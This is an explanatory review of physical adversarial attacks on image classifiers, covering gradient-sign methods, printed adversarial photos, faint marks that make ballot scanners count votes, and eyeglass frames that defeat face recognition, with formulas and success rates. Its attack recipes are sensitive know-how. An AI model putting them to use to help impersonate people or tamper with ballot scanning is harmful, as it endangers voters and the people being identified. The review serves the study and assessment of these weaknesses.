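# Real-World Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning: The Early Cases and What They Showed

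## What a physical adversarial attack is

An adversarial example is an input, such as an email, a sound recording or a photograph, that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Researchers call the alteration the perturbation, and it is often slight enough that a person would still easily give the right answer. In a physical adversarial attack, the attacker changes an object, a sound or the light in a scene, and the target system's camera or microphone picks up the result. Stickers on a road sign are a well-known example.

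Research on physical attacks grew rapidly in 2016, about three years after researchers found that image-recognition networks were vulnerable to digital ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, now cites cases in which a model mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs, autonomous vehicles swerved towards oncoming traffic, and a system misidentified people wearing glasses. Each began as a demonstration in which researchers chose the target and the conditions. Headline results leave out details needed to judge how far such a demonstration shows that a system in everyday use is at risk. Many of those details follow from how the attacks work.

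### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each described by three numbers, for red, green and blue. An ordinary image file stores each as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software may then rescale to between 0 and 1. A picture 224 pixels on a side, a common input size for image networks, contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

A classifier is a model that takes in all of those numbers and gives one label to the whole image. Modern classifiers are neural networks with many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces a score for each possible label. A formula called softmax converts these scores into percentages, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. A detector's task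 is harder because it must find the objects in a scene, draw a box round each and label each box.

Training sets the network's weights automatically. The software compares the network's output for a labelled image with the correct label and computes a number called the loss, usually written J, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low percentage. It then computes the gradient of the loss, a list of how fast J would rise if each weight rose slightly. The software uses these rates to change every weight a little in the direction that lowers J. After many such changes, the network labels most images correctly.

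### Choosing the perturbation

An attacker can run the same machinery with the weights held fixed and the pixels free to move. The gradient with respect to the pixels gives, for each of the 150,000 or so numbers in the image, the direction of change that would make the loss worse. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

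x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, x′ the adversarial one, θ the weights and y the correct label. ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. The attacker moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. If no value may move by more than ε, moving every value by the full ε in this way raises the loss the most, at least while the loss is roughly linear. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, so the attack needs very little compute.

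A simple linear model shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose the model multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values by its own weight and adds up the results to get a score. A positive score means "panda" and a negative one means "gibbon". Some weights are positive and some are negative, with an average size of 0.001. The attacker changes each pixel value by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about two and a half steps out of 255 and too small to see. One such change moves the score by only about 0.00001, but the attacker chooses the direction of each change so that they all lower the score. Together they lower it by 150,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1.5. If the model started at 75% for "panda" (a score of about 1.1 under the usual logistic conversion), it ends at about 40%, and the label changes to "gibbon".

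Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score in this example by only about 0.004, because its effects mostly cancel. To match the attack, noise would have to shift each value by nearly 4 on a scale that is only 1 wide. The attack works because it aligns the changes with the weights, and its effect grows with the number of pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues write the shift in the score as εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight.

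The method also works on real networks, which are not linear. In Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known demonstration, the classifier GoogLeNet labeled an image "gibbon" instead of "panda" after a perturbation with ε = 0.007, equivalent to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. On handwritten digits, with a much larger ε of 0.25, one type of neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The error rate of a simpler model that distinguished 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read the digits, but perturbations with ε = 0.25 are plainly visible, so the digit results are not evidence about invisible changes.

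One step is less reliable on ordinary photographs. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports an error rate of around 63–69% on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, for any ε between 2 and 32 out of 255. Roughly a third of the altered images still got the right label, and increasing ε sixteenfold made little difference.

That plateau fits badly with Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that adversarial examples arise because networks are "too linear". In a strictly linear model, a larger ε keeps pushing the score in the same direction. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption. Many networks divide their input space into regions and apply a linear formula within each, so the test counted the regions along the straight path from an image to its adversarial version. The path crossed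 many regions, and more in the gradient-sign direction than in random directions. This rules out the strict linear explanation but leaves room for a looser one, in which the loss climbs fairly steadily across many regions. The finding does not make the attack any less effective, and the combined effect of many small aligned changes is still the best first intuition for why it works.

### Aim, knowledge and what counts as success

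The recipe above is untargeted: any wrong answer will do. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong answer, and the attacker gets it by moving the pixels so as to lower the loss for that answer. Targeted attacks are harder, and usually more worrying. Mistaking one breed of dog for another is an error of little interest, while a stop sign that becomes a speed-limit sign is a different matter. (Some of the security literature uses "targeted" for an attack on a particular user or sample, and speaks of "error-specific" attacks instead.)

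Computing the gradient requires the model's weights. An attack is called white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the model's structure and parameters, and black-box otherwise. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, points out that even a black-box attacker always knows something about the target. Anyone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals. That is often enough to train a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it and try the result on the real target. This approach depends on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Transfer is common but far from certain. When Goodfellow and colleagues passed adversarial digits between two versions of a network, one trained to resist the attack, the error rate was 19.6% in one direction and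 40.9% in the other.

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect. A trial could be one photograph, one frame of video or one complete drive past a sign, and the rate means little unless the reader knows which. Frames from a single drive look much alike, so a thousand of them provide far less evidence than a thousand independent tests. Success also usually means that one model gave a wrong output. For a system-level effect, such as a car failing to stop, the error must also last long enough to matter, and the rest of the system must act on it.

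A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Results obtained under different threat models are hard to compare, and a failed attack can be as misleading as a successful one. Biggio and Roli give an example from 2013, when Šrndić and Laskov tried to get malicious PDF files past a nonlinear classifier. Their most aggressive strategy worked on 0.025% of the files, which they attributed to the classifier's nonlinearity. The success rate was actually low because the attack was suited to linear models. When a gradient-based method became available, they used it to show that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable too.

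### From spam filters to photographs

The digital work began with spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who incurs a penalty for each change to a message. Their filter scored each word by how strongly it suggested spam and added up the scores, so, as in the panda example, enough small contributions could outweigh a large one. In a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94. When the adversary could add up to 20 well-chosen words to each message, it missed all 481. A second filter, which took this strategy into account, missed only 93, but the experiment assumed that each side knew the other's parameters, which is more than either would probably know in practice.

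*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) extended the idea to nonlinear models by following the gradient in many small steps. Its main test was on PDF malware. The classifiers counted keywords in a file's structure, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removal might break the file. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was nearly always enough to evade a linear classifier. An attacker who trained a substitute model on just 100 files did almost as well as one with full knowledge of the classifier. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, because their gradient was close to zero far from the decision boundary and the search stalled. An extra term that favored files resembling legitimate ones let the search continue.

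In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to understand what image networks had learned, so they searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected to see meaningful changes, perhaps to the background or the shape of the object, but the altered pictures looked the same as the originals. They named these pictures adversarial examples and found that many of them also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. Their search was slow, but the following year Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a one-step method that produced adversarial examples quickly enough to use them in training. This training reduced the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network was still highly confident in its remaining mistakes.

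The emphasis on invisible changes comes from this second line of work, and Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception in security. Small perturbations are good for testing how unstable a network is, but an attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works and will do better to use everything the situation allows. Stickers, for example, can allow large, visible changes to an object.

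### What changes outside the computer

In all of these attacks, the attacker feeds the altered numbers directly to the model. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, noted that earlier work on neural networks had always assumed such access, and tested what happens when the model gets its input from a camera. Many adversarial images were still misclassified after being printed and photographed with a phone. In a physical attack, the attacker controls the first two of the four steps that Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*: computing the perturbation, manufacturing it, capturing it with a sensor, and seeing whether the model errs.

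Physical attacks appeal to attackers because they don't require breaking into the target's computer. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) argues that a plausible attacker on road traffic has no control over a car's systems but can reach the objects the car relies on. The paper also explains why such attacks are difficult, using a road sign as an example.

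The attacker cannot set pixel values directly, and the camera's sensor may not register a change of one or two steps out of 255. The perturbation therefore has to be larger, which usually makes it visible to people too. The attacker also cannot alter the background. A digital attack spreads its changes over the whole image, including the sky and trees, while a sticker covers only part of a road sign, and the background behind the sign shifts as the car moves.

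The linear example gives a rough idea of how much a sticker can do. If the sticker covers 2% of the image, the attacker can change 3,000 values instead of 150,000. Changing each by 0.5 rather than 0.01 moves the score by 3,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 1.5, the same as before. Strong contrast can make up for a small area, which is one reason physical attacks tend to be conspicuous patterns, often disguised as graffiti or decoration. If the camera is twice as far away, though, the sticker covers a quarter as many pixels and the shift drops to under 0.4.

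A printer cannot produce every colour that a computed perturbation might contain, and it reproduces the others with some error. The attacker also does not control the camera, its distance and angle, the light, or any dirt on the lens. A digital attacker can compute a new perturbation for every image, but the sticker has to work unchanged in all of the images that the camera takes as the car approaches. Detectors are harder to fool because they must also locate the object, and in some early experiments signs of this kind did not fool them.

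## Printed images photographed with a phone

The simplest physical test of an adversarial example is to print it, photograph the page and run the photo through a classifier. Kurakin and colleagues did this in 2016 with 24 sets of 102 pictures, targeting Inception v3, a Google classifier that chooses among the 1,000 labels of the ImageNet collection. They computed every perturbation as if the image file would be fed directly to the model, and did not adjust it for printing or photography. An attacker who made those adjustments should succeed more often, so the researchers regarded their success rates as a lower bound.

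### Three attacks, from coarse to fine

The experiment compared three attacks, none of which could change any pixel value by more than ε on a scale of 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues kept ε at 16 or below, where people see faint noise at most. Their "fast" attack is the one-step fast gradient sign method.

The basic iterative method takes many small steps instead:

x₀ = x,  xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₙ, y)))

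Here xₙ is the image after n steps and α is the step size, set to 1. The attack recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can change direction where the fast attack would overshoot. "Clip" keeps each pixel value within ε of the original. With ε = 16, the attack takes 20 steps.

Both of these attacks are untargeted, but the iterative least-likely class method is targeted. To produce a striking error, such as a dog classified as an aeroplane, the attacker chooses the label that the classifier rated least likely for the original picture. The steps are the same, except that the formula uses the loss for the chosen label and has a minus sign in front of α, because the attacker now wants to lower that loss.

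Iterative attacks produce subtler perturbations than the fast attack. A pixel value can go up in one step and down in the next, so many pixels end up changed by much less than the limit, and the pattern is finer. Iterative attacks were also more effective on digital images. With ε = 16, Inception v3 still recognised 36.3% of pictures after the fast attack, 28.4% after the basic iterative attack and 1.0% after the least-likely class attack.

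### From the office printer to the classifier

Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial pictures side by side on a Ricoh office printer and photographed the sheets with a hand-held Nexus 5X phone. QR codes in the corners of each sheet let software find the page, correct the perspective and crop out each picture. They discarded any photo in which the software missed a code, typically losing 3–6% of the images. They deliberately did not control the lighting, distance or angle, but they took all the photos indoors with the phone pointing roughly straight at the page.

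They ran each attack on two sets of pictures. In the average case, they chose 102 pictures at random. In the prefiltered case, they kept only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly when clean and wrongly, with at least 80% confidence, after the digital attack. The prefiltered case represents an attacker who can choose which picture to display and check in advance that the attack works on the file.

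"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" introduced the destruction rate to separate the effect of printing from the strength of the original attack. The rate is the share of working digital adversarial examples that stop working after a transformation. Suppose the classifier recognises 80 of 100 clean pictures, and the attack makes it mislabel 60 of those 80. If it labels 24 of the 60 correctly after printing and photographing, the destruction rate is 24/60, or 40%. The 20 pictures it could not recognise when clean are excluded.

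These are the results for ε = 16, counting only the classifier's first choice of label (its "top-1" answer):

| Attack | Clean photos correct | Adversarial photos correct | Destruction rate, average case | Destruction rate, prefiltered case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 79.8% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 72.9% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely class | 71.1% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

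The two accuracy columns show the average case. The attacks rank in the opposite order on printed images, so the weakest attack on digital images is the strongest on printed ones.

Kurakin and colleagues concluded that an attacker using the fast method could expect the classifier to mislabel about two-thirds of the photos. That is right, but the classifier also mislabelled a fifth of the clean photos, so the attack accounts for about 43 percentage points. For the least-likely class attack the difference is only 11 points, and with ε = 4 it is one point. The samples are also small. With 102 pictures, the margin of error is about nine points, and the 12.5% destruction rate is based on roughly 50, but the gap between 12.5% and 72.2% is still far too large to be due to chance.

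### Why the finer perturbations died first

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared three digital patterns with camera images of their printed copies and found that 99.34% of the pixels differed on average. The fast attack changes every pixel value by as much as the limit allows, so much of the change survives printing and photographing. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the iterative attacks depend on precise relationships between pixel values, which the printer and camera destroy.

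They tested simpler transformations on 1,000 digital images, again with ε = 16, and the results fit this explanation. Changing the brightness or contrast, which shifts the pixel values together and leaves the pattern largely intact, destroyed fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative examples and fewer than 20% of the least-likely class ones. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression, which disturb fine detail, destroyed up to 80–90% of the examples from the iterative attacks.

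The prefiltered results are more surprising. Prefiltering lowered the destruction rate for the fast attack but raised it for both iterative attacks, even though an attack that fools the classifier with high confidence would be expected to have some margin. Kurakin and colleagues argue that the iterative attacks often reach high confidence through finely tuned perturbations that printing ruins. The pictures selected for these attacks may also have been easier to recognise, so that the correct label returned as soon as the perturbation weakened. The classifier recognised 93–96% of the clean photos in the prefiltered sets for the iterative attacks, against 82% for the fast attack.

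### What the experiment left open

The attacker in this experiment had several advantages. Kurakin and colleagues had full access to the model and could change every pixel of the picture, whereas someone wearing adversarial eyeglass frames can change only the frames. The QR codes also ensured that the classifier received a cropped, squared-up image. Later researchers found that printed images of this kind often fail to fool classifiers at other distances and angles.

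Kurakin and colleagues showed that white-box access is not always necessary. They held several of their printed pictures up to the TensorFlow Camera Demo, an open-source phone app that ran a different classifier from the one they had used to build the attack. The app recognised a clean print of a washing machine but mislabelled the adversarial versions. They repeated the demonstration live at GeekPwn 2016, a security contest. They reported no success rate, so the demonstration shows that printed examples can transfer to another classifier but gives little evidence of how often they do.

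The destruction rate also counts an adversarial image as surviving if it receives any wrong label, even when the attacker wanted a particular one. Jan, Messou and colleagues (2019), in *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, ran a similar test on Inception v3 with 102 pictures and counted how often the photo received the attacker's chosen label. With ε = 30, a plain iterative attack succeeded on every digital image and on none of the photos. Raising ε to 70 brought the rate on photos to 1%. An attacker using this method could sometimes cause an error after printing but had almost no control over which wrong label the model gave.

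### Planning for the printer

One remedy is to account for the printer and camera when calculating the perturbation. Jan and colleagues first tried expectation over transformation, a method that optimises a perturbation for its average effect over many simulated viewing conditions. The classifier then gave the chosen label to 78% of the photos. Next, they trained a neural network on 200 pictures and photographs of their printed copies to imitate how printing and photographing change an image. Adding this network to the method raised the rate to 91%. The perturbations worked about as well with a different phone or printer, but the rate fell to 35–54% on three other classifiers.

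These attacks are more visible than the ones from 2016. Jan and colleagues used nearly twice Kurakin and colleagues' largest ε, and they added the perturbation to a simulated photograph that already differed from the original picture. *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images* (Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues, 2025) shows a starker trade-off between success and visibility. Its target was a system that identifies the printer behind a document, which is unusually hard to attack because reprinting the altered document restores the traces that the attacker removed. A plain iterative attack fooled the system on 10% of 20 documents, and one that simulated printing and scanning fooled it on 70%. But the second attack also used a much larger ε, 0.4 instead of 0.03, so the comparison doesn't show how much the simulation helped.

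Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, kept the perturbation small and used a real printer and camera instead of a simulation. Nobody has a formula for this equipment from which to compute a gradient, so at every step the team printed and photographed the picture, calculated the loss from the photo, and computed the gradient as if the equipment had changed nothing. This shortcut, called a straight-through estimator, is crude but reasonable, because brightening a pixel in the file normally brightens the same spot in the photo, and a gradient-sign attack needs only the direction of the change, not its size.

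With ε = 4, the target classifier recognised none of Xu and colleagues' six pictures in the photos. It recognised three after an ordinary iterative attack with the same ε, and five when the pictures were clean. So an almost invisible perturbation can survive printing, which the 2016 results had left in doubt. But six pictures is a very small sample, and the same printer and phone were used to build and test the attack. An attacker would need the model's weights and would have to practise beforehand, making 13 prints for each 12-step attack.

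### Faint marks on ballots

Document scanners normally read flat pages at a fixed distance in steady light, conditions that would be artificial for a car's camera. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) therefore studied paper ballots in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, where a scanner must decide whether each bubble is blank or filled. In their scenario, an attacker who has compromised a ballot-printing company adds faint marks to blank bubbles so that the scanner counts them as votes. The attacker could plausibly have white-box access, because US voting-system guidelines require manufacturers to publish how their machines classify marks.

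They trained six models and attacked 500 blank bubbles with ε = 16, a level they judged invisible on paper. On digital images, all six models read every altered bubble as filled. Laser printers imitate grey with patterns of black dots, which obscured much of the alteration. After printing and scanning, two of the models read every bubble correctly, and two others got 84% and 96% right. A vision transformer called CaiT got only 14% right. A simple linear model got none right, but it had also misread 15% of the unaltered printed bubbles. These averages may understate the danger, because all blank bubbles are supposed to look alike and an attacker could reprint the single version that works best.

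Digital tests were also a poor guide to which attack would work best on paper. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, printed and scanned 144,000 altered ballot bubbles to test six kinds of attack on four models. When they limited the change to each pixel, as Kurakin and colleagues had, two of the models misread every digital bubble but read every printed one correctly. Limiting the total change across the bubble instead cut one of those models' accuracy on paper to 71%. That attack can concentrate its change on a few pixels, which may help it survive printing and scanning. But the perturbations that printed most faithfully were not the most effective, so fidelity alone does not explain the result.

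They also worked out how many altered ballots it would take to change an election. Suppose candidate B leads candidate A by 45% to 44%, and 11% of voters leave the race blank. An altered ballot gives A a vote if the voter left the race blank, and cancels a vote for B because the machine sees two marks. On average, the lead disappears once the altered share of ballots reaches

0.01 / (1 + 0.01 − 0.45) ≈ 1.8%

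This assumes that the attack works on every altered ballot and that officials discard ballots with two marks. In this example, nearly half of the altered ballots would show a double vote, which might attract attention. Neither team attacked a model in use in US elections. Officials can also audit the paper ballots after the election, which can show them that the reported outcome is wrong even if they don't learn why.

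## Eyeglass frames that fool face recognition

Someone who wants to fool a face-recognition system has to wear the perturbation. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) began with digital attacks that could change any pixel of a face. These always succeeded, and they changed each pixel by an average of only 1.7 on the 0–255 scale. Nobody could recolour their skin that precisely, and printing and scanning such a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, about 13 times the size of the perturbation.

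The team therefore required attacks to be physically realisable and inconspicuous. A physically realisable attack changes only the attacker's appearance and still works after printing, small head movements and capture by a camera. An inconspicuous attack does not attract the attention of a bystander or a guard watching the video. Heavy make-up, for example, can defeat a bank's surveillance software but may alert the guard. An inconspicuous attacker can also plausibly blame any failure on the software. Eyeglass frames suit both requirements because they are easy to print and commonly worn.

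The attacker aims to make the system misidentify the wearer, either as anyone else (an untargeted attack, called dodging) or as one chosen person (a targeted attack, called impersonation). If the system is trained to recognize ten people, including the wearer, any of nine wrong answers counts as dodging, but only one counts as impersonating a given person.

### The objective, term by term

To impersonate a target t, the attacker looks for the colouring of the frames, r, that minimises

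Σ loss(f(x + r), t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The sum runs over a set of photos x of the wearer, and f is the face-recognition network. The constants κ₁ and κ₂, which Sharif and colleagues set to 0.15 and 0.25, weight the other two terms.

The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the target, so it is 4.6 at a probability of 1% and 0.1 at 90%. The software adds up the loss over about 30 photos to favour a colouring that works for most of them, because one computed from a single photo might work only for that expression and tilt of the head. At every step, it also randomly shifts the frames by up to three pixels and rotates them by up to four degrees, because glasses move on the face. For dodging, the attacker replaces the target with the wearer's own identity and reverses the sign of the loss, which lowers the probability of the right answer.

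TV stands for total variation, a measure of how abruptly the colour changes between neighbouring pixels:

TV(r) = Σ √((rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

Here rᵢ,ⱼ is the value of the pixel in row i and column j. Frames in one solid colour score zero, while each pixel in a checkerboard of 0s and 1s adds √2. Keeping this term low removes fine detail that cameras capture badly and makes the frames look more natural.

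NPS is the non-printability score. For one pixel of colour p̂ it is

NPS(p̂) = ∏ |p̂ − p|

where the product runs over every colour p that the printer can produce, and |p̂ − p| is the distance between the two colours. The score for the frames is the sum over their pixels.

Suppose a printer can produce only black (0, 0, 0) and white (1, 1, 1), and the attack calls for a light grey (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). The grey is √(3 × 0.8²) ≈ 1.39 from black and √(3 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.35 from white, so its score is 1.39 × 0.35 ≈ 0.48. A lighter grey of 0.9 scores 0.27, and white scores zero, so minimising the score moves the colour towards white. Adding the distances instead of multiplying them would not work, because every grey would get the same total of 1.73.

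To find out which colours their printer could produce, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the more than 10,000 colours in the photo to a representative 30. They also recorded how the printer distorted each colour, so they could choose the input that would print closest to the colour they wanted.

### Three authors in a windowless room

The team attacked two networks that it had built from an existing one, which recognised 2,622 celebrities. One recognised 10 people, five from the lab and five celebrities, and the other recognised 143, three team members and 140 celebrities. Both identified about 97% of test photos correctly. The wearers had to be among the people the networks were trained to recognise, because the networks would always misidentify anyone else, making a test of dodging meaningless.

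The first three authors wore the frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image, or roughly 9,800 of its 150,528 pixel values. Printing a pair cost about 22 cents, and computing its pattern took up to 4.4 hours on a laptop. The attacks were white-box. In each attack, the wearer stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows. The wearer kept a neutral expression and moved slightly while a colleague took 30–50 photos, each of which counted as one trial.

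Dodging succeeded in every photo for four of the six pairings of wearer and network, and in 97.22% and 80% of photos for the other two. The 80% was for the first author against the 10-person network. His standard frames never fooled it, and he got this result only with larger frames that covered 10% of the image. He was the only person in that network's training photos who wore glasses, and the team suspected that the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

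Impersonation was much less consistent. The paper's introduction quotes success rates of 87.87%, 88% and 16.13%, all of them from the 10-person network. These are the results for both networks:

| Network | Wearer | Target | Photos labelled as the target | Same, with a confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Third author | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | Second author | First author | 88.00% | 75.00% |
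| 10 people | First author | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | Third author | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Second author | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | First author | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The success rates vary partly because each one comes from a single pair of frames on a single wearer. The 16.13% rate represents 5 successes in 31 photos, all taken in one session and therefore similar. Nearly every photo succeeds if the frames move the wearer's face well past the network's decision boundary for the target, but success depends on small differences in pose if they only just reach it.

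Sharif and colleagues suggest that some targets are especially hard for some people to impersonate. When they tested frames digitally on the 2,622-person network, 91.67% of impersonations succeeded, and they thought the failures occurred where other people's identities lay between the wearer and the target. That cannot fully explain the pattern, because the 143-person network gave two perfect scores. Visible resemblance does not explain it either, since a 41-year-old man passed for Milla Jovovich. To impersonate Clive Owen, the first author again needed the larger frames, possibly because the network associated him with glasses.

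The last column matters more for security because operators commonly make a system reject a face unless the system's confidence in the match exceeds a threshold. The team set this threshold at 0.85 for the small network and 0.90 for the large one, which lowered the average success rate from 68% to 54%. Sharif and colleagues remark that one success in six might be enough to get through a door that allows unlimited attempts. But with the threshold in place, the two weak impersonations failed in every photo.

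### Experiments that stayed digital

The same paper describes two extensions that the team tried only on image files. One was a black-box attack on Face++, a commercial service that lets customers train a recogniser on their own photos. The team trained a recogniser there on the same ten people. For each photo they submitted, the service returned the three most likely names with confidence scores, and the attack used only this output.

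The attack began with 25 randomly coloured pairs of glasses and used particle swarm optimisation, which repeatedly moves each design towards the best ones found so far. If the target was not among the three names, the attack first aimed for someone who was and continued from there. All four impersonations succeeded in each of three runs. The average number of queries ranged from 25 to 134, far below the service's limit of 50,000 free queries a month. The easiest case took one batch of 25, which suggests that almost random frames were enough. Randomly coloured glasses also dodged recognition in several photos straight away.

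The other extension aimed to stop software from detecting a face at all. The Viola–Jones face detector, then the most popular, puts each part of an image through a series of increasingly complex tests and discards it as soon as it fails one. An attacker therefore only has to make the face fail one test. Sharif and colleagues hid 19 of 20 faces this way, but with a noticeable average change of 16.06 per pixel. After adding accessories such as a blond wig or a winter hat to the pictures, they hid all 20 with a further average change of 3.01 per pixel. They left physical tests of this attack to later work.

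### Frames designed by a generator

The 2016 experiments did not measure whether people would notice the frames. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) concluded that no formula captured inconspicuousness well, so they collected thousands of pictures of real glasses and trained a neural network, the generator, to produce similar patterns. A second network learned to tell real patterns from generated ones. The generator then learned to fool both this network and the face recogniser.

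Three authors again wore the resulting glasses, this time moving their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle in front of a video camera. They attacked four networks, counting each video frame as a trial, with about 75 trials per attack. On average, dodging succeeded in 97% of trials, compared with 67% for the 2016 method, and impersonation succeeded in about 70%, compared with 31%. Ordinary glasses could not account for these rates, because adding non-adversarial glasses to photos caused dodging in only 3–22% of cases and impersonation in about 1% at most.

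The 70% average overstates how well the attack would work for someone who needs to pass for one particular person. When an impersonation failed, the team picked another target at random, and they went through 22 targets to get the 12 results they report. The average also falls to 37% if only images above the confidence threshold count.

The newer eyeglass frames also worked under changing light, but only because the team had modelled the lighting in advance. Without that step, one wearer's dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%. The attacks transferred moderately well between two types of network. Of the video frames that dodged the first type, 44–52% also dodged the second, but only 20–28% of those that dodged the second also dodged the first.

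Sharif and colleagues tested how inconspicuous the frames were by showing 301 people pictures of frames and asking which designs were real. Participants judged 61% of the real designs to be real, compared with 45% of the generated designs made for physical attacks and 34% of those from the 2016 method. The newer designs were clearly more convincing than the 2016 ones, but participants saw flat pictures of patterns, and a guard looking at a person wearing the glasses might react differently.

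### Newer recognisers and liveness checks

The networks in these studies assigned each face a name from a fixed list. Recognisers today usually convert each face into a list of numbers and accept two photos as the same person if their lists are similar enough. In the survey *Face De-Identification*, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) trace the development of physical attacks on these newer systems, from glasses to stickers on hats, make-up, printed face masks and projected light.

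Some of these attacks now need little knowledge of the target. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) used about 10,000 similarity scores from the ArcFace recogniser to design a grey patch for the forehead. The printed patch also fooled FaceNet, which they had not used in designing it. However, FaceNet dates from 2015 and is a fairly easy target.

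In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues painted stripes and chevrons on the faces of 20 volunteers, took 1,120 photos and tested ten recognisers. The best pattern lowered average accuracy at matching photos of the same person from 99.5% to 80.2%, while a random pattern lowered it only to 94.9%. The effect depended heavily on the recogniser. Accuracy fell to around 50% for two versions of FaceNet but stayed above 90% for five of the ten recognisers. The same pattern had cut average accuracy to 26.2% in a simulation with an image generator, so most of the effect disappeared on real faces.

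The experiment used good lighting and a small number of volunteers, which made recognition easy. The paint might work better against a search through millions of faces. Several volunteers said their phones would not unlock while they were wearing it. Borsukiewicz and colleagues think phones may apply a stricter threshold. If so, a failed unlock is weak evidence that a surveillance system would fail too.

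Many systems also run a liveness check, meant to confirm that a live person is in front of the camera rather than a photo, screen or mask. Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, call using such props a presentation attack. Someone in adversarial glasses is a live person and might pass the check more easily than someone using a prop, but neither eyeglass paper tested this. The best evidence about products concerns AT3D, a 3D-printed adversarial surface worn on the face. Wei and colleagues report that it got past four commercial services for detecting fakes, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. They point out that the field lacks standard tests of liveness checks under varied conditions.

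A recent attack on liveness checks shows why such tests are needed. *Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) used a sheet of glass, angled in front of a camera, to reflect a target's face from a tablet onto the attacker's. Five face recognisers, each set to accept 1% of impostors, matched the combined image to the target in 0–7.3% of video frames. Three liveness detectors accepted 80–96% of the strongest attack frames as live. But the attackers were photos on a laptop screen, which a liveness detector should reject, and the detectors accepted 90–95% of those even without the reflection. Two of the three were less likely to judge the images live when the reflection was added. The experiment shows that these detectors were poor at spotting screens, but not how they would treat a live person behind the glass.

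Earlier physical studies also rarely included closed commercial camera systems, according to *From Pixels to Reality* (2026). That paper demonstrated dodging patches shown on a phone screen and tested them on commercial recognition services and a real camera.

### Crime and privacy

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues considered both criminal and legitimate uses of the frames. An impersonator might unlock someone else's laptop, or mislead the police by seeming to be in several places at once. A shopper might want to avoid recognition in a store that tracks customers' faces. Wei and colleagues treat this whole line of research, including the glasses, as a way to protect people from unwanted identification.

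Their definition of protection is stricter than dodging because it also requires that the altered face not match anyone else. In the eyeglass experiments, a dodged photo counted as a success when the network's top prediction was another person. If a real system worked like that, a protester who dodged it could put a stranger's name on the police's list. A confidence threshold reduces this risk because it allows the system to return no match.

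A protester who wants privacy also needs the glasses to work more reliably than a burglar does, because the protester has to go unrecognised in almost every frame from every camera, while the burglar may need to fool a door camera only once. At the generated glasses' 97% dodging rate, the network would still recognise the wearer in about two frames of a 75-frame video.

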